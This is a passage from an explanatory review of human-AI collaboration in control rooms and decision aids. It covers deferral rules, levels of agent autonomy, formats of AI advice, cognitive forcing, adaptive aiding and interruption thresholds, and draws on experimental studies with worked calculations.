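A harder problem arises when the operator's accuracy depends on which cases they receive. The 85% and 90% in the table describe someone who sees all kinds of alarm. Once the agent takes the ordinary ones, the operator sees only odd cases, has nothing normal to compare them with and gets less practice. If their accuracy on these remaining alarms drops by ten points, total accuracy falls from 91.5% to 87.5%. Applying the rule to the new figures would then give the partial-data alarms to the agent, which raises total accuracy to 89.0% but leaves the operator with 100 strange alarms and even less practice.

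Breaking the rule could give better results. Giving the operator 100 of the ordinary alarms loses ten correct answers, because the agent is better at those. If that were enough practice to restore the operator's old accuracy, the total would be 90.5%. These numbers are invented, and having fewer alarms could instead make the operator more accurate by leaving more time for each. But the basic rule treats human accuracy as fixed, and Bainbridge's argument about fading skill gives good reason to expect that it isn't. Anyone who installs such a system should measure the operators' accuracy again after the division has changed their work.

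Training a system to defer is also harder than applying the rule. Researchers have difficulty minimising the number of wrong decisions directly, so they minimise a substitute that is easier to handle. Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent one, meaning that minimising it leads to the best rule given enough data and a flexible enough model. In real systems, both data and model flexibility are limited. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that several later substitutes can miss a perfect division of the cases even when the model can represent one.

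The classifier should also learn different things if it will work with an operator. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) analyses the benefit of training a system to cover a person's weaknesses instead of minimising its average error. An agent with limited capacity should get good at the alarms that operators misjudge, even if its overall accuracy suffers. To learn which alarms these are, it needs records of operators judging similar cases. These records are expensive to collect, so the paper also gives methods for choosing which cases to ask people about. Where several operators are on duty, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proposes estimating the answer separately from each expert's chance of being right, which would let a system send an alarm to the dispatcher who knows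 that part of the grid.

Deferral, where the agent handles some cases and passes the rest to the operator, suits work made up of many separate cases whose answers someone can check later, such as scans or alarms. It is a poor fit for a developing grid failure, because the cases affect each other and the operator is responsible for all of them, including those the agent never passed on.

### The objection to dividing the work

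Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject dividing tasks by listing what people and machines each do best. The title refers to lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which engineers have used since the 1950s to assign tasks. Such lists assume that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the work. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes the work, because people adapt their skills and routines to the machine. They would replace the question of who does what with "How do we make them get along together?"

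Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues turned that question into a design method, which they call coactive design. A designer goes through the job step by step and asks who could do each step, who could help, and what each party would need from the other. Some of these dependencies are unavoidable, as when one party has information that the other must have. Others are optional, as when one could warn the other of a mistake. The designer then builds the interface around the dependencies, so that it supports three things:

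- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing and what it knows.
- Predictability: each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does, by giving orders, advice or warnings.

The telephone call about Ledvice shows what starting from dependencies adds to the design. In the four-stage scheme, a dispatcher gathers that information and an agent might do the analysis. This allocation looks complete but gives the dispatcher no way to tell the agent that Ledvice has stopped producing, and the agent's calculation is wrong until it takes that into account. A designer who started from dependencies would probably have noticed this gap. They would also let the dispatcher see that a proposed remedy relied on data from 11:50 (observability), know that the agent would not start a switching sequence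 while the dispatcher was testing another (predictability), and tell the agent to stop searching for switching solutions and look for the missing power station (directability).

The objection also applies to learning to defer. The rule treats the operator's accuracy as an input, but that accuracy depends partly on how the work is divided, as in the example of the operator who loses practice.

Defenders of levels can fairly reply that they never assumed automation simply replaces human work. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that a model was needed because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is nearly Dekker and Woods's premise. Mica Endsley, who has studied situation awareness since the 1980s, keeps the level of automation as one design choice among several. The slides of Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* treat which function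 to automate, how much and when as separate choices, and allow the level for a task to change during the work. Even with good communication, somebody has to decide whether the agent may open a line by itself. Levels also make experiments possible, since researchers could not have found the trade-off between routine work and breakdowns without some way of ranking systems by how automated they were.

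Critics answer that a ranking is useful only if it predicts something. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to David Kaber, another researcher on levels of automation, agree with him that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

The two approaches serve different purposes, and a designer can use both. Levels help a designer limit an agent's authority and compare systems. Analysing dependencies is better for finding what the operator and the agent need to tell each other, which was the more urgent gap on 4 July. However, it produces a long list of requirements for one particular job and no simple measure for comparing two designs.

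### Levels defined by the operator's role

Agents that plan their own work have revived interest in levels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five of them by what the user does:

| Level | User's role | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request or suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any time |
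| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; may have no way to take control directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies missing information and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and can switch the agent off |

The names can be confusing, because a dispatcher who only watches an agent at level 5 is still the operator in the control-room sense and is still responsible for what happens.

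Unlike the older scheme, which describes what the machine does at each stage, this one describes what control the person has left, so it makes some losses of control easier to see. When an agent moves from level 2 to level 3, the user can lose the ability to edit the agent's work or take it over, and has to send a request instead. That is a large change for a dispatcher with a half-finished switching sequence on the screen, even though the increase in the agent's initiative may sound small.

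Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a calculator that runs unattended in the background has high autonomy. They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that takes a lot of expertise, and level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. They worry that users at level 4 may rubber-stamp the agent's requests, and that the agent may not reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

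Other frameworks have started to build on the scheme. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to sort a company's agents by risk and applies stricter governance at higher levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents it alongside two other ways to measure autonomy, by the agent's role and by its performance on tasks.

Feng and colleagues propose assigning an agent's level by running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding human involvement until it reaches a required success rate. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. But this measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. An agent that could do the whole job alone would be rated level 5 even if its designers had made it ask permission at every step. To find out how much autonomy an agent has by design, a tester would have to check what it does when the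 user says no or doesn't answer.

Assigning one level to a whole agent also causes problems in a control room. The agent that Mylonas and colleagues tested looks most like level 4, but running the grid is the kind of high-stakes expert work for which Feng and colleagues recommend level 1. Assigning a separate level to each kind of action, as in that agent's approval rule, mostly resolves the conflict.

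*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) partly does this for software engineering, where people give coding agents jobs of very different sizes. It defines autonomy by whether an agent has the authority to carry out a task, break it into parts, start it unasked or change how the collaboration works. The same agent can have a different level of autonomy for each task and context. On a power grid, an agent might have authority to start a simulation whenever loads look wrong, but not to open a line or change the list of actions that need a dispatcher's approval.

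## The form and order in which advice is given

Designers of an agent that may only advise still decide how much of its reasoning the operator sees, and whether the operator sees the advice before or after forming a view. These choices strongly affect how often people follow wrong advice. They usually affect overall accuracy less, because a presentation that makes people question wrong advice tends to make them question correct advice too.

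### Five forms of the same advice

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes an aid that helps a clinician choose among seven diagnoses for a skin lesion. Suppose the aid gives basal cell carcinoma a probability of 62%, melanoma 21%, actinic keratosis 12% and the other four diagnoses a combined 5%. These probabilities are illustrative, but the signs below come from Miller's example.

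| Form | What the clinician sees | What the clinician must then do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare recommendation | Basal cell carcinoma | Accept or reject it, going by their own view and the aid's record |
| With confidence | Basal cell carcinoma, 62% | Decide whether 62% is enough to act on |
| With an explanation | Basal cell carcinoma, because of the location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding | Check that the signs are there and that they justify the diagnosis |
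| Candidate set | Basal cell carcinoma, melanoma or actinic keratosis | Choose among the three, or order a test that separates them |
| Evidence for and against | The same four signs in favour of basal cell carcinoma; asymmetry, itching and a recent colour change against it; similar lists for other diagnoses on request | Choose which diagnoses to examine, weigh the evidence and decide |

The first three forms omit melanoma, the most dangerous of the three leading diagnoses, although the aid gives it a one-in-five chance. The confidence figure at least shows that another diagnosis is possible, but it is useful only if the aid is calibrated, meaning that it is right in about 62% of the cases where it reports 62% confidence.

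Designers can build a candidate set with conformal prediction. They take lesions with known diagnoses that the aid did not train on, and record the probability it gave to each correct diagnosis. They then find the cut-off that 95% of those probabilities meet or exceed. For a new lesion, the aid lists every diagnosis at or above the cut-off, so a cut-off of 8% would produce the three in the table. If new patients resemble the earlier ones, about 95% of the lists will contain the right diagnosis. This is an average, so lists for unusual lesions may omit the right diagnosis more often. Miller expects a set to stop people fixating on one answer, but supports this with an argument rather than an experiment.

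The last form is evaluative AI, which Miller proposes. The aid may rule out unlikely options, but it makes no recommendation, and the clinician chooses which hypotheses to test. Miller objects that an ordinary explanation gives reasons for the aid's answer and against the others, so it doesn't help a clinician who disagrees to examine an alternative. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

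Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the person has time to explore. He concedes that it is unlikely to reduce mental effort.

### When explanations help

Checking an explanation against the case should make an operator more likely to agree with good advice and less likely to agree with bad advice. But operators can also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, which makes them more likely to agree with both. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that this second response is common because checking every explanation is hard work, so people rely on a general impression of how good the AI is.

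*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation. In the study, 27 students solved visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation, and could change their answer each time. The explanations made the students more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 before the prediction, 3.61 after it and 3.81 after the explanation.

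In two further experiments, separate groups of about 20 students saw different forms of advice. One experiment, with 100 students, used the visual puzzles and the other, with 80, used verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten, which gives

team accuracy = 0.6 × agreement with correct advice + 0.4 × recovery from wrong advice

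where recovery means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and finding the right one.

| Task and form of advice | Agreement | Recovery | Team accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual, probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal, prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
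| Verbal, probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, no form of advice did reliably better than the prediction alone. On the verbal questions, the AI's explanations improved agreement and recovery, and students who saw them scored higher than the AI, which scored 60%. This may not be complementarity, because no group answered the verbal questions unaided.

A likely reason for the difference is that verbal explanations of visual patterns are harder to check. A reader can compare each step of an argument about a passage with the text, but has to turn a description of a visual pattern back into shapes first. But the experts' explanations were verbal too and did much worse than the AI's, so the match between explanation and task can't be the whole reason. The two experiments also used different AI models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot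 isolate the cause.

Confidence displays also failed in the verbal experiment because the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so students had little warning. Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

A checkable explanation from a grid agent would list the measurements behind a recommendation and when the agent took them. An operator could accept a fluent paragraph about network stability in less time than it would take to check it.

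### Evidence without a recommendation

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled test of evaluative AI. They asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The aid calculated how strongly each feature of a house, such as its age, supported each price:

weight of evidence = log( P(feature | this price) / P(feature | any other price) )

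A positive weight is evidence for the price, and a negative weight is evidence against it. If 60% of high-priced houses are new but only 20% of the others are, being new adds log 3 in favour of a high price. The aid adds the weights as if the features were independent, so it can count the same evidence twice when features are related, as an operator can.

The aid was wrong about half of the houses. The researchers counted how often participants who did not see its prediction gave the same answer as the aid.

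| What participants saw | Same answer as the aid when it was wrong | Different answer when it was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prediction and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% |
| That evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the prediction led people to agree with fewer wrong predictions, but those who saw only one set of evidence also disagreed with many correct ones. People who saw the evidence for all three prices avoided most of that loss and took no longer. This format didn't help when the evidence was misleading. In a follow-up, the correct price for one house was high, but the evidence pointed clearly to medium, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium.

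*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit. Its 450 participants reported illegal posts on a mock social network and picked the German law each post broke. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a single recommendation with a reason chose correctly 46% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw arguments for and against several laws. The arguments helped most when the wrong law closely resembled the right one, which is when a plausible recommendation is most dangerous. When the AI was right, people who saw the recommendation chose correctly slightly more often (86.7% versus 82.0%) and decided faster (a median of 204 seconds versus 236).

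Both studies made the AI wrong half of the time, which favours any design that makes people doubt it. The results suggest how often an AI has to be wrong before evidence alone gives more correct decisions than a recommendation:

break-even error rate = loss when the AI is right / (loss when right + gain when wrong)

For Sekwenz and colleagues, this is 4.7 / (4.7 + 28.0), or about 14%. For Le and colleagues, it is at least 24%, because some people who avoided the aid's wrong answer will have chosen another wrong one. Both figures are rough, since the 4.7-point loss could be due to chance and people would probably treat a more accurate AI differently. But a recommendation may well be the better form for an agent that is wrong in one case out of fifty, as long as its error rate stays that low in the situation where it is used.

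Average accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistakes people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, studied this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell real cases from false ones and how much evidence they require before saying yes. If a person accepts a share H of the real cases and a share F of the false ones, then

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

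threshold = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))

where Z reverses the Φ of the shared-evidence model, turning a share back into a position on the bell curve.

Suppose half of all alarms are real faults. One dispatcher accepts 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones, and another accepts 70% and 10%. Both are right 80% of the time and have a sensitivity of 1.8, but their thresholds are −0.38 and +0.38. The first sends crews to more false alarms, and the second misses more real faults.

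In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. Compared with no AI, a recommendation lowered people's threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation left the threshold about the same, but people took an average of 48.5 seconds to decide, compared with 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation.

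Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. But they estimated the baseline threshold at 1.16, which is very cautious, so the recommendations moved people towards the neutral point of zero. Whether that is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. It would be worrying in a criminal investigation, their example, but perhaps welcome at a triage station where staff were missing urgent cases.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes having several models with different sources and styles of reasoning debate the hypotheses and the evidence. The proposal is still a research agenda, but such a debate might expose misleading evidence of the kind that fooled people about the house, as long as at least one model had a source the others lacked.

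### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface rule that makes people think before they see or accept advice. Doctors were already using the idea, for example in checklists and in pauses before a final diagnosis, when Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

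With the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made people click a button to see them, choose for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds. On questions where the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people given immediate advice and 27% for people using the forcing designs. Forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, it made no difference, with 57% correct against 56%.

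The errors should have been fairly easy to spot. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and each error came from omitting the one with the most carbohydrate, so comparing the list with the photograph would have exposed it. Few people caught the omission, which suggests that an easy check is not enough if nothing prompts people to make it. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than it helped others.

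Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a less encouraging trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change their minds. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but made it get less accurate during the trial. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

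The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would have scored 50%. One group answered before seeing the AI's advice, and the accuracy of these initial answers did not decline. After the first block, answers given with the advice were less accurate than these initial ones, so the group that answered first must have been giving up correct answers. In the last block, that group's final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. The researchers had predicted that answering first would lead to higher accuracy. Only six of the 48 physicians reported noticing the decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes.

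With 24 people per group and ten recordings per block, that reversal is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, but better evidence that it isn't a reliable safeguard. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so confusing material might explain part of the drop. But the physicians' unaided accuracy held up on the same material. A collapse from 90% to zero within 40 cases is unusually fast, and the physicians had no patient to examine and little other clinical information.

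Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. The physicians' confidence in their unaided answers did fall, even though those answers stayed just as accurate. But over the whole trial, their confidence in their final answers and their trust in the AI fell by almost the same amount, just over a third of a point on five-point scales.

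The physicians also had a good reason to defer to the AI. Anyone who is less than 96% accurate should usually side with a system that is 96% accurate, and they couldn't have known that the figure was out of date. People who form a view first can see that they disagree with the AI, but not who is wrong. In the food task, they could look for the answer in the AI's explanation, whereas in the heart-sound trial the AI's advice was a single word. This may be why forcing people to form a view first helped in one study and not in the other, although the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

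The order in which advice is given seems to affect how much people defer to it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when it came with an explanation. Le and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists who formed a view first relied less on the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Asking for the operator's view first is therefore most useful where the operator is often right and the agent is often wrong.

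It can't replace monitoring the agent itself. One physician sees too few cases to tell a failing system from a run of bad luck. A hospital or developer that compares the AI's answers with later diagnoses across many patients could detect the decline much sooner and correct the 96% that the physicians relied on.

### Losing the option to say "I don't know"

In most of these experiments people had to choose an answer, but real operators can often decline to. In a control room, admitting ignorance prompts someone to ask for more data. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how having AI advice available affects whether people decline to answer.

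Across their five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that Step 3.5 Flash, the language model giving the advice, almost always got wrong. More advanced models often answered most of them correctly, so the results are about how people respond to wrong advice, not how accurate AI is.

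In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The rates were 44% and 3% in a repeat with prepared AI answers. In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The last of these experiments showed the AI's answer automatically.

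| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

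People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some of them must have dropped answers they knew or could have worked out. They were also much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average when no money was at stake was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

Having money at stake helped a little. Where people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake did so less often. In the experiment with reminders, they consulted it about 4.5 times in six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without money at stake. In all three experiments, people with money at stake also gave more correct answers when AI was available, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI to weaken the incentive's effect on declining, but found no sign of this in any of the experiments.

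Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI and money at stake got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Without AI, the average loss was half a cent. The stakes were tiny, and people might be more careful if more money or their professional reputation were at stake.

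The experiments can't show what happens when the AI is usually right. Declining less often would then be sensible, because the advice would fill real gaps in what people know. But even a good agent will sometimes get a question it can't answer. If it answers anyway, as fluently as usual, the operator may not realise they need to look for the answer elsewhere.

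## When the agent should speak, wait or take over

Good advice can do harm if it interrupts an operator dealing with something more urgent, and it is useless if it arrives too late to affect the decision. An agent that shows every message immediately behaves the same way on a quiet night shift as in the eight minutes after V411 failed. Adaptive aiding instead changes the amount, form or timing of help according to the operator's state or the situation.

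### How an adaptive aid works

An adaptive aid works in a loop of measuring the operator or the task, estimating how much help the operator needs, adjusting the help, and measuring again to see whether the adjustment worked. Avionics magazine (2005) reported on a military system that held back medium- and low-priority messages while a soldier was concentrating but still delivered urgent ones.

*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes an air traffic control system that measures mental workload and adapts the display in response. Twelve students near the end of their training wore scalp electrodes while directing simulated traffic. The software tracked two brain rhythms that change with mental effort, and learned each student's pattern from two three-minute sessions, one easy and one hard. It averaged a workload score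 over 30 seconds and changed the display whenever the score passed that student's threshold. The changed display hid aircraft that would not cross the student's sector, showed only critical alerts, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio and made collision warnings more conspicuous.

Each student handled one 15-minute scenario with this help available and one without. The help came on more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic, as intended. Students reacted faster with the help available (p = 0.045, where 0.05 is the usual cut-off for statistical significance), and their workload scores in heavy traffic were lower (p = 0.04). They also rated their workload lower on a questionnaire, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.068).

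The evidence is weak because the experiment had only 12 students and its results were borderline. It also compared adaptive help with no help, so it can't show that the brain readings mattered. A clearer display might have been just as useful if it had stayed on the whole time or appeared at random.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation and found that it improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.5. Some of the comparison groups had fixed automation and others had none, so part of this evidence has the same problem. The paper gives only approximate pooled values and omits some of the studies it discusses from its reference list, so its figures are a rough guide at best.

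### What triggers a change

| Trigger | What starts the change | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | A line fails or a serious alarm sounds | The event may not overload this operator, and overload can build up without any such event |
| Performance | The operator gets slower or makes more errors | Help arrives only once the operator is struggling |
| Physiology | Brain activity or heart rate passes a threshold | The readings are noisy, and the operator has to wear sensors |
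| Request | The operator asks for help | Asking takes attention, and people who need help may not ask |

Johnson reports the largest gains for triggers based on the operator's state and the smallest for those based on performance, but doesn't give a figure for each. Performance triggers can also add stress, because people worry that the machine will take over as soon as they slip.

Physiological triggers can give many false readings when overload is rare. The classifier that Aricò and colleagues used was right 75% of the time on the calibration data, before the 30-second averaging. If an operator were overloaded 10% of the time, and a detector were right 75% of the time whether or not they were overloaded, only a quarter of its overload readings would be real. At 95% accuracy, which an earlier study reached with about 30 seconds of signal, roughly one overload reading in three would still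 be false. False readings matter little if the aid only highlights an aircraft, but more if it hides an alert that the operator had time to deal with.

Help that lowers the operator's workload can push the workload score below the threshold, which turns the help off and makes the workload rise again. Averaging the score over time reduces this oscillation but delays the response. If the score jumps from 40 to 80 and the threshold is 60, a 30-second average takes 15 seconds to reach the threshold. Designers can also set two thresholds, so that help turns on at 60, for example, but stays on until the score falls below 45.

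A mode change can surprise the operator. Johnson warns that people may fail to take over in an emergency because they expect the automation to handle it. The display should therefore show which tasks the agent is handling and why that changed. Handing work back to the operator is even riskier, because a low workload score may mean either that they have spare capacity or that they have stopped following the process and lost the working storage they need to take control.

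### When an interruption is worth it

Whether a particular message should interrupt the operator depends on more than how busy they are. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), treated this as a decision under uncertainty. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It used an email's wording to estimate how likely the user was to want this help.

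Let p be the probability that the operator wants help. B is the benefit of giving help that they want, compared with staying silent. H is the harm of interrupting when they don't want it. On average, interrupting gains

p × B − (1 − p) × H

The agent should interrupt when this is above zero, which means when

p > H / (H + B)

With a benefit of 6 and a harm of 4, the threshold is 4 / (6 + 4), or 0.4. If the operator is concentrating on another task and the harm rises to 14, the threshold rises to 14 / (6 + 14), or 0.7. An agent that is 60% sure its help is wanted should speak in the first case and wait in the second.

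An agent should sometimes speak even when the operator's workload is heavy, because missing help can also do more damage when time is short. If the benefit rises from 6 to 21 along with the harm, the threshold falls back to 0.4. For the Czech dispatchers, the news that Ledvice had stopped producing would have justified almost any interruption, while a reminder about routine maintenance could have waited until the afternoon.

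The formula also applies to taking over, but an unwanted action usually does far more harm than an unwanted message. If switching a line unasked would have a harm of 54 if unwanted and a benefit of 6 if wanted, the agent would have to be more than 90% sure that the switch was wanted. An agent therefore needs a separate threshold for each kind of action.

LookOut could also ask before helping. Asking is slightly less useful than immediate help when the person wants help, but much less annoying when they don't. Suppose asking has a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1, while immediate help has the original values of 6 and 4. The agent should then wait if p is below 0.17, ask if p is between 0.17 and 0.75, and help without asking if p is higher. A busy operator finds questions disruptive too. If the harm of asking rises to 4 and that of immediate help to 14, the agent should ask only if p is between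 0.44 and 0.91.

Even help that someone wants can come too early. Horvitz found that people preferred to read a message before LookOut offered to act on it, and that they spent more time on longer ones, so the program adjusted its delay to the message's length. A grid agent could similarly wait for a dispatcher to finish a switching step before showing a message that will still be useful 20 seconds later.

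### Workload and alerts in cyber defence

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose an adaptive system for a submarine. A sailor who already tracks other vessels and plans the use of weapons would also watch for attacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. They cite a 2023 industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with 67% of them.

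The proposed system estimates workload from data the submarine already records, so nobody has to wear sensors. Tracking more than 15 vessels, making three or more manoeuvres in an hour or travelling at periscope depth would each count as high workload. As workload rises, the AI handles more of the low-value alerts by itself. For the most serious alerts, it shows the sailor only the riskiest step in its reasoning.

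The system estimates workload separately from exposure, which is the likelihood that the submarine's current outside connections could produce a real attack. During a routine communications session, workload is low and exposure is high, so the sailor should see more alerts. The sailor should see fewer while the crew is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, because workload is high and exposure is low. In Horvitz's formula, workload raises the harm of interrupting, and exposure raises the probability that an alert matters. A system that considered only workload would hold back alerts during a busy passage with open connections, when an attack could do great damage.

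An attacker could exploit such a system by making the operator look busy. Conklin and colleagues therefore exclude some signals, including how quickly the display changes. But their design still uses the number of alerts as a sign of workload, and an attacker could inflate that number too.

To keep the sailor from approving whatever the AI does, the system regularly makes them review some alerts it could have handled. It also keeps a record of every alert it handled alone, so someone can check those decisions later. The design is still untested. Its central claim is that the submarine's data can predict when people review alerts badly, and Conklin and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis.

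### Advice under time pressure

Operators in a hurry may benefit most from advice, but they have the least time to check it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

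| | No countdown | Countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct judgements that became wrong with AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong side, which the researchers count as automation bias. In 29 other cases, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. When experts followed the AI across the 25% threshold, they therefore lost slightly more correct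 judgements than they gained.

The weights measure anchoring, which is how much seeing a number shifts a person's later estimate. If the AI's estimate was ten points higher, the expert's final estimate was 4.1 points higher on average without the countdown and 4.8 points higher with it. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI, but it did not make automation bias more frequent. When automation bias occurred, the errors were larger under time pressure, but that could be chance because there were only 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

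The experts never repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how much of the change the AI caused. Some estimates would have crossed the 25% line anyway, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. The measured weight on the AI is probably too high as well, since a careful expert will often move toward the correct answer, and so toward a good AI's estimate, without relying on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown.

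If people check advice less when they are rushed, the benefit in Horvitz's formula must account for wrong advice. Suppose correct advice has a value of 10 and wrong advice has a value of −10. Advice that is right 80% of the time is then worth 8 − 2 = 6 on average, as in the first example. If it is right only 65% of the time, it is worth 3, and the threshold for interrupting rises from 0.4 to 0.57. An agent that becomes less accurate in unusual situations should therefore interrupt less readily in them, unless its message is a fact that the operator can check at a glance.

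### Learning a support policy from data

Designers can also use records of past decisions to learn when and how an agent should help. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a task in which people chose the better of two exercise programmes for a fictional person. Offline reinforcement learning uses existing data to learn a policy, a rule that assigns to each situation the action estimated to lead to the best results.

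The researchers described each situation, or state, by five facts:

- which of four topics decided the question, such as safety or the person's exercise goal
- whether the AI's recommendation was right
- how well the participant had done on that topic so far
- how much the participant knew at the start
- whether the participant scored high or low on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought

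The last four facts have two values each, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each state, the policy could give no help, an explanation alone, an explanation with a recommendation, or a button that revealed both.

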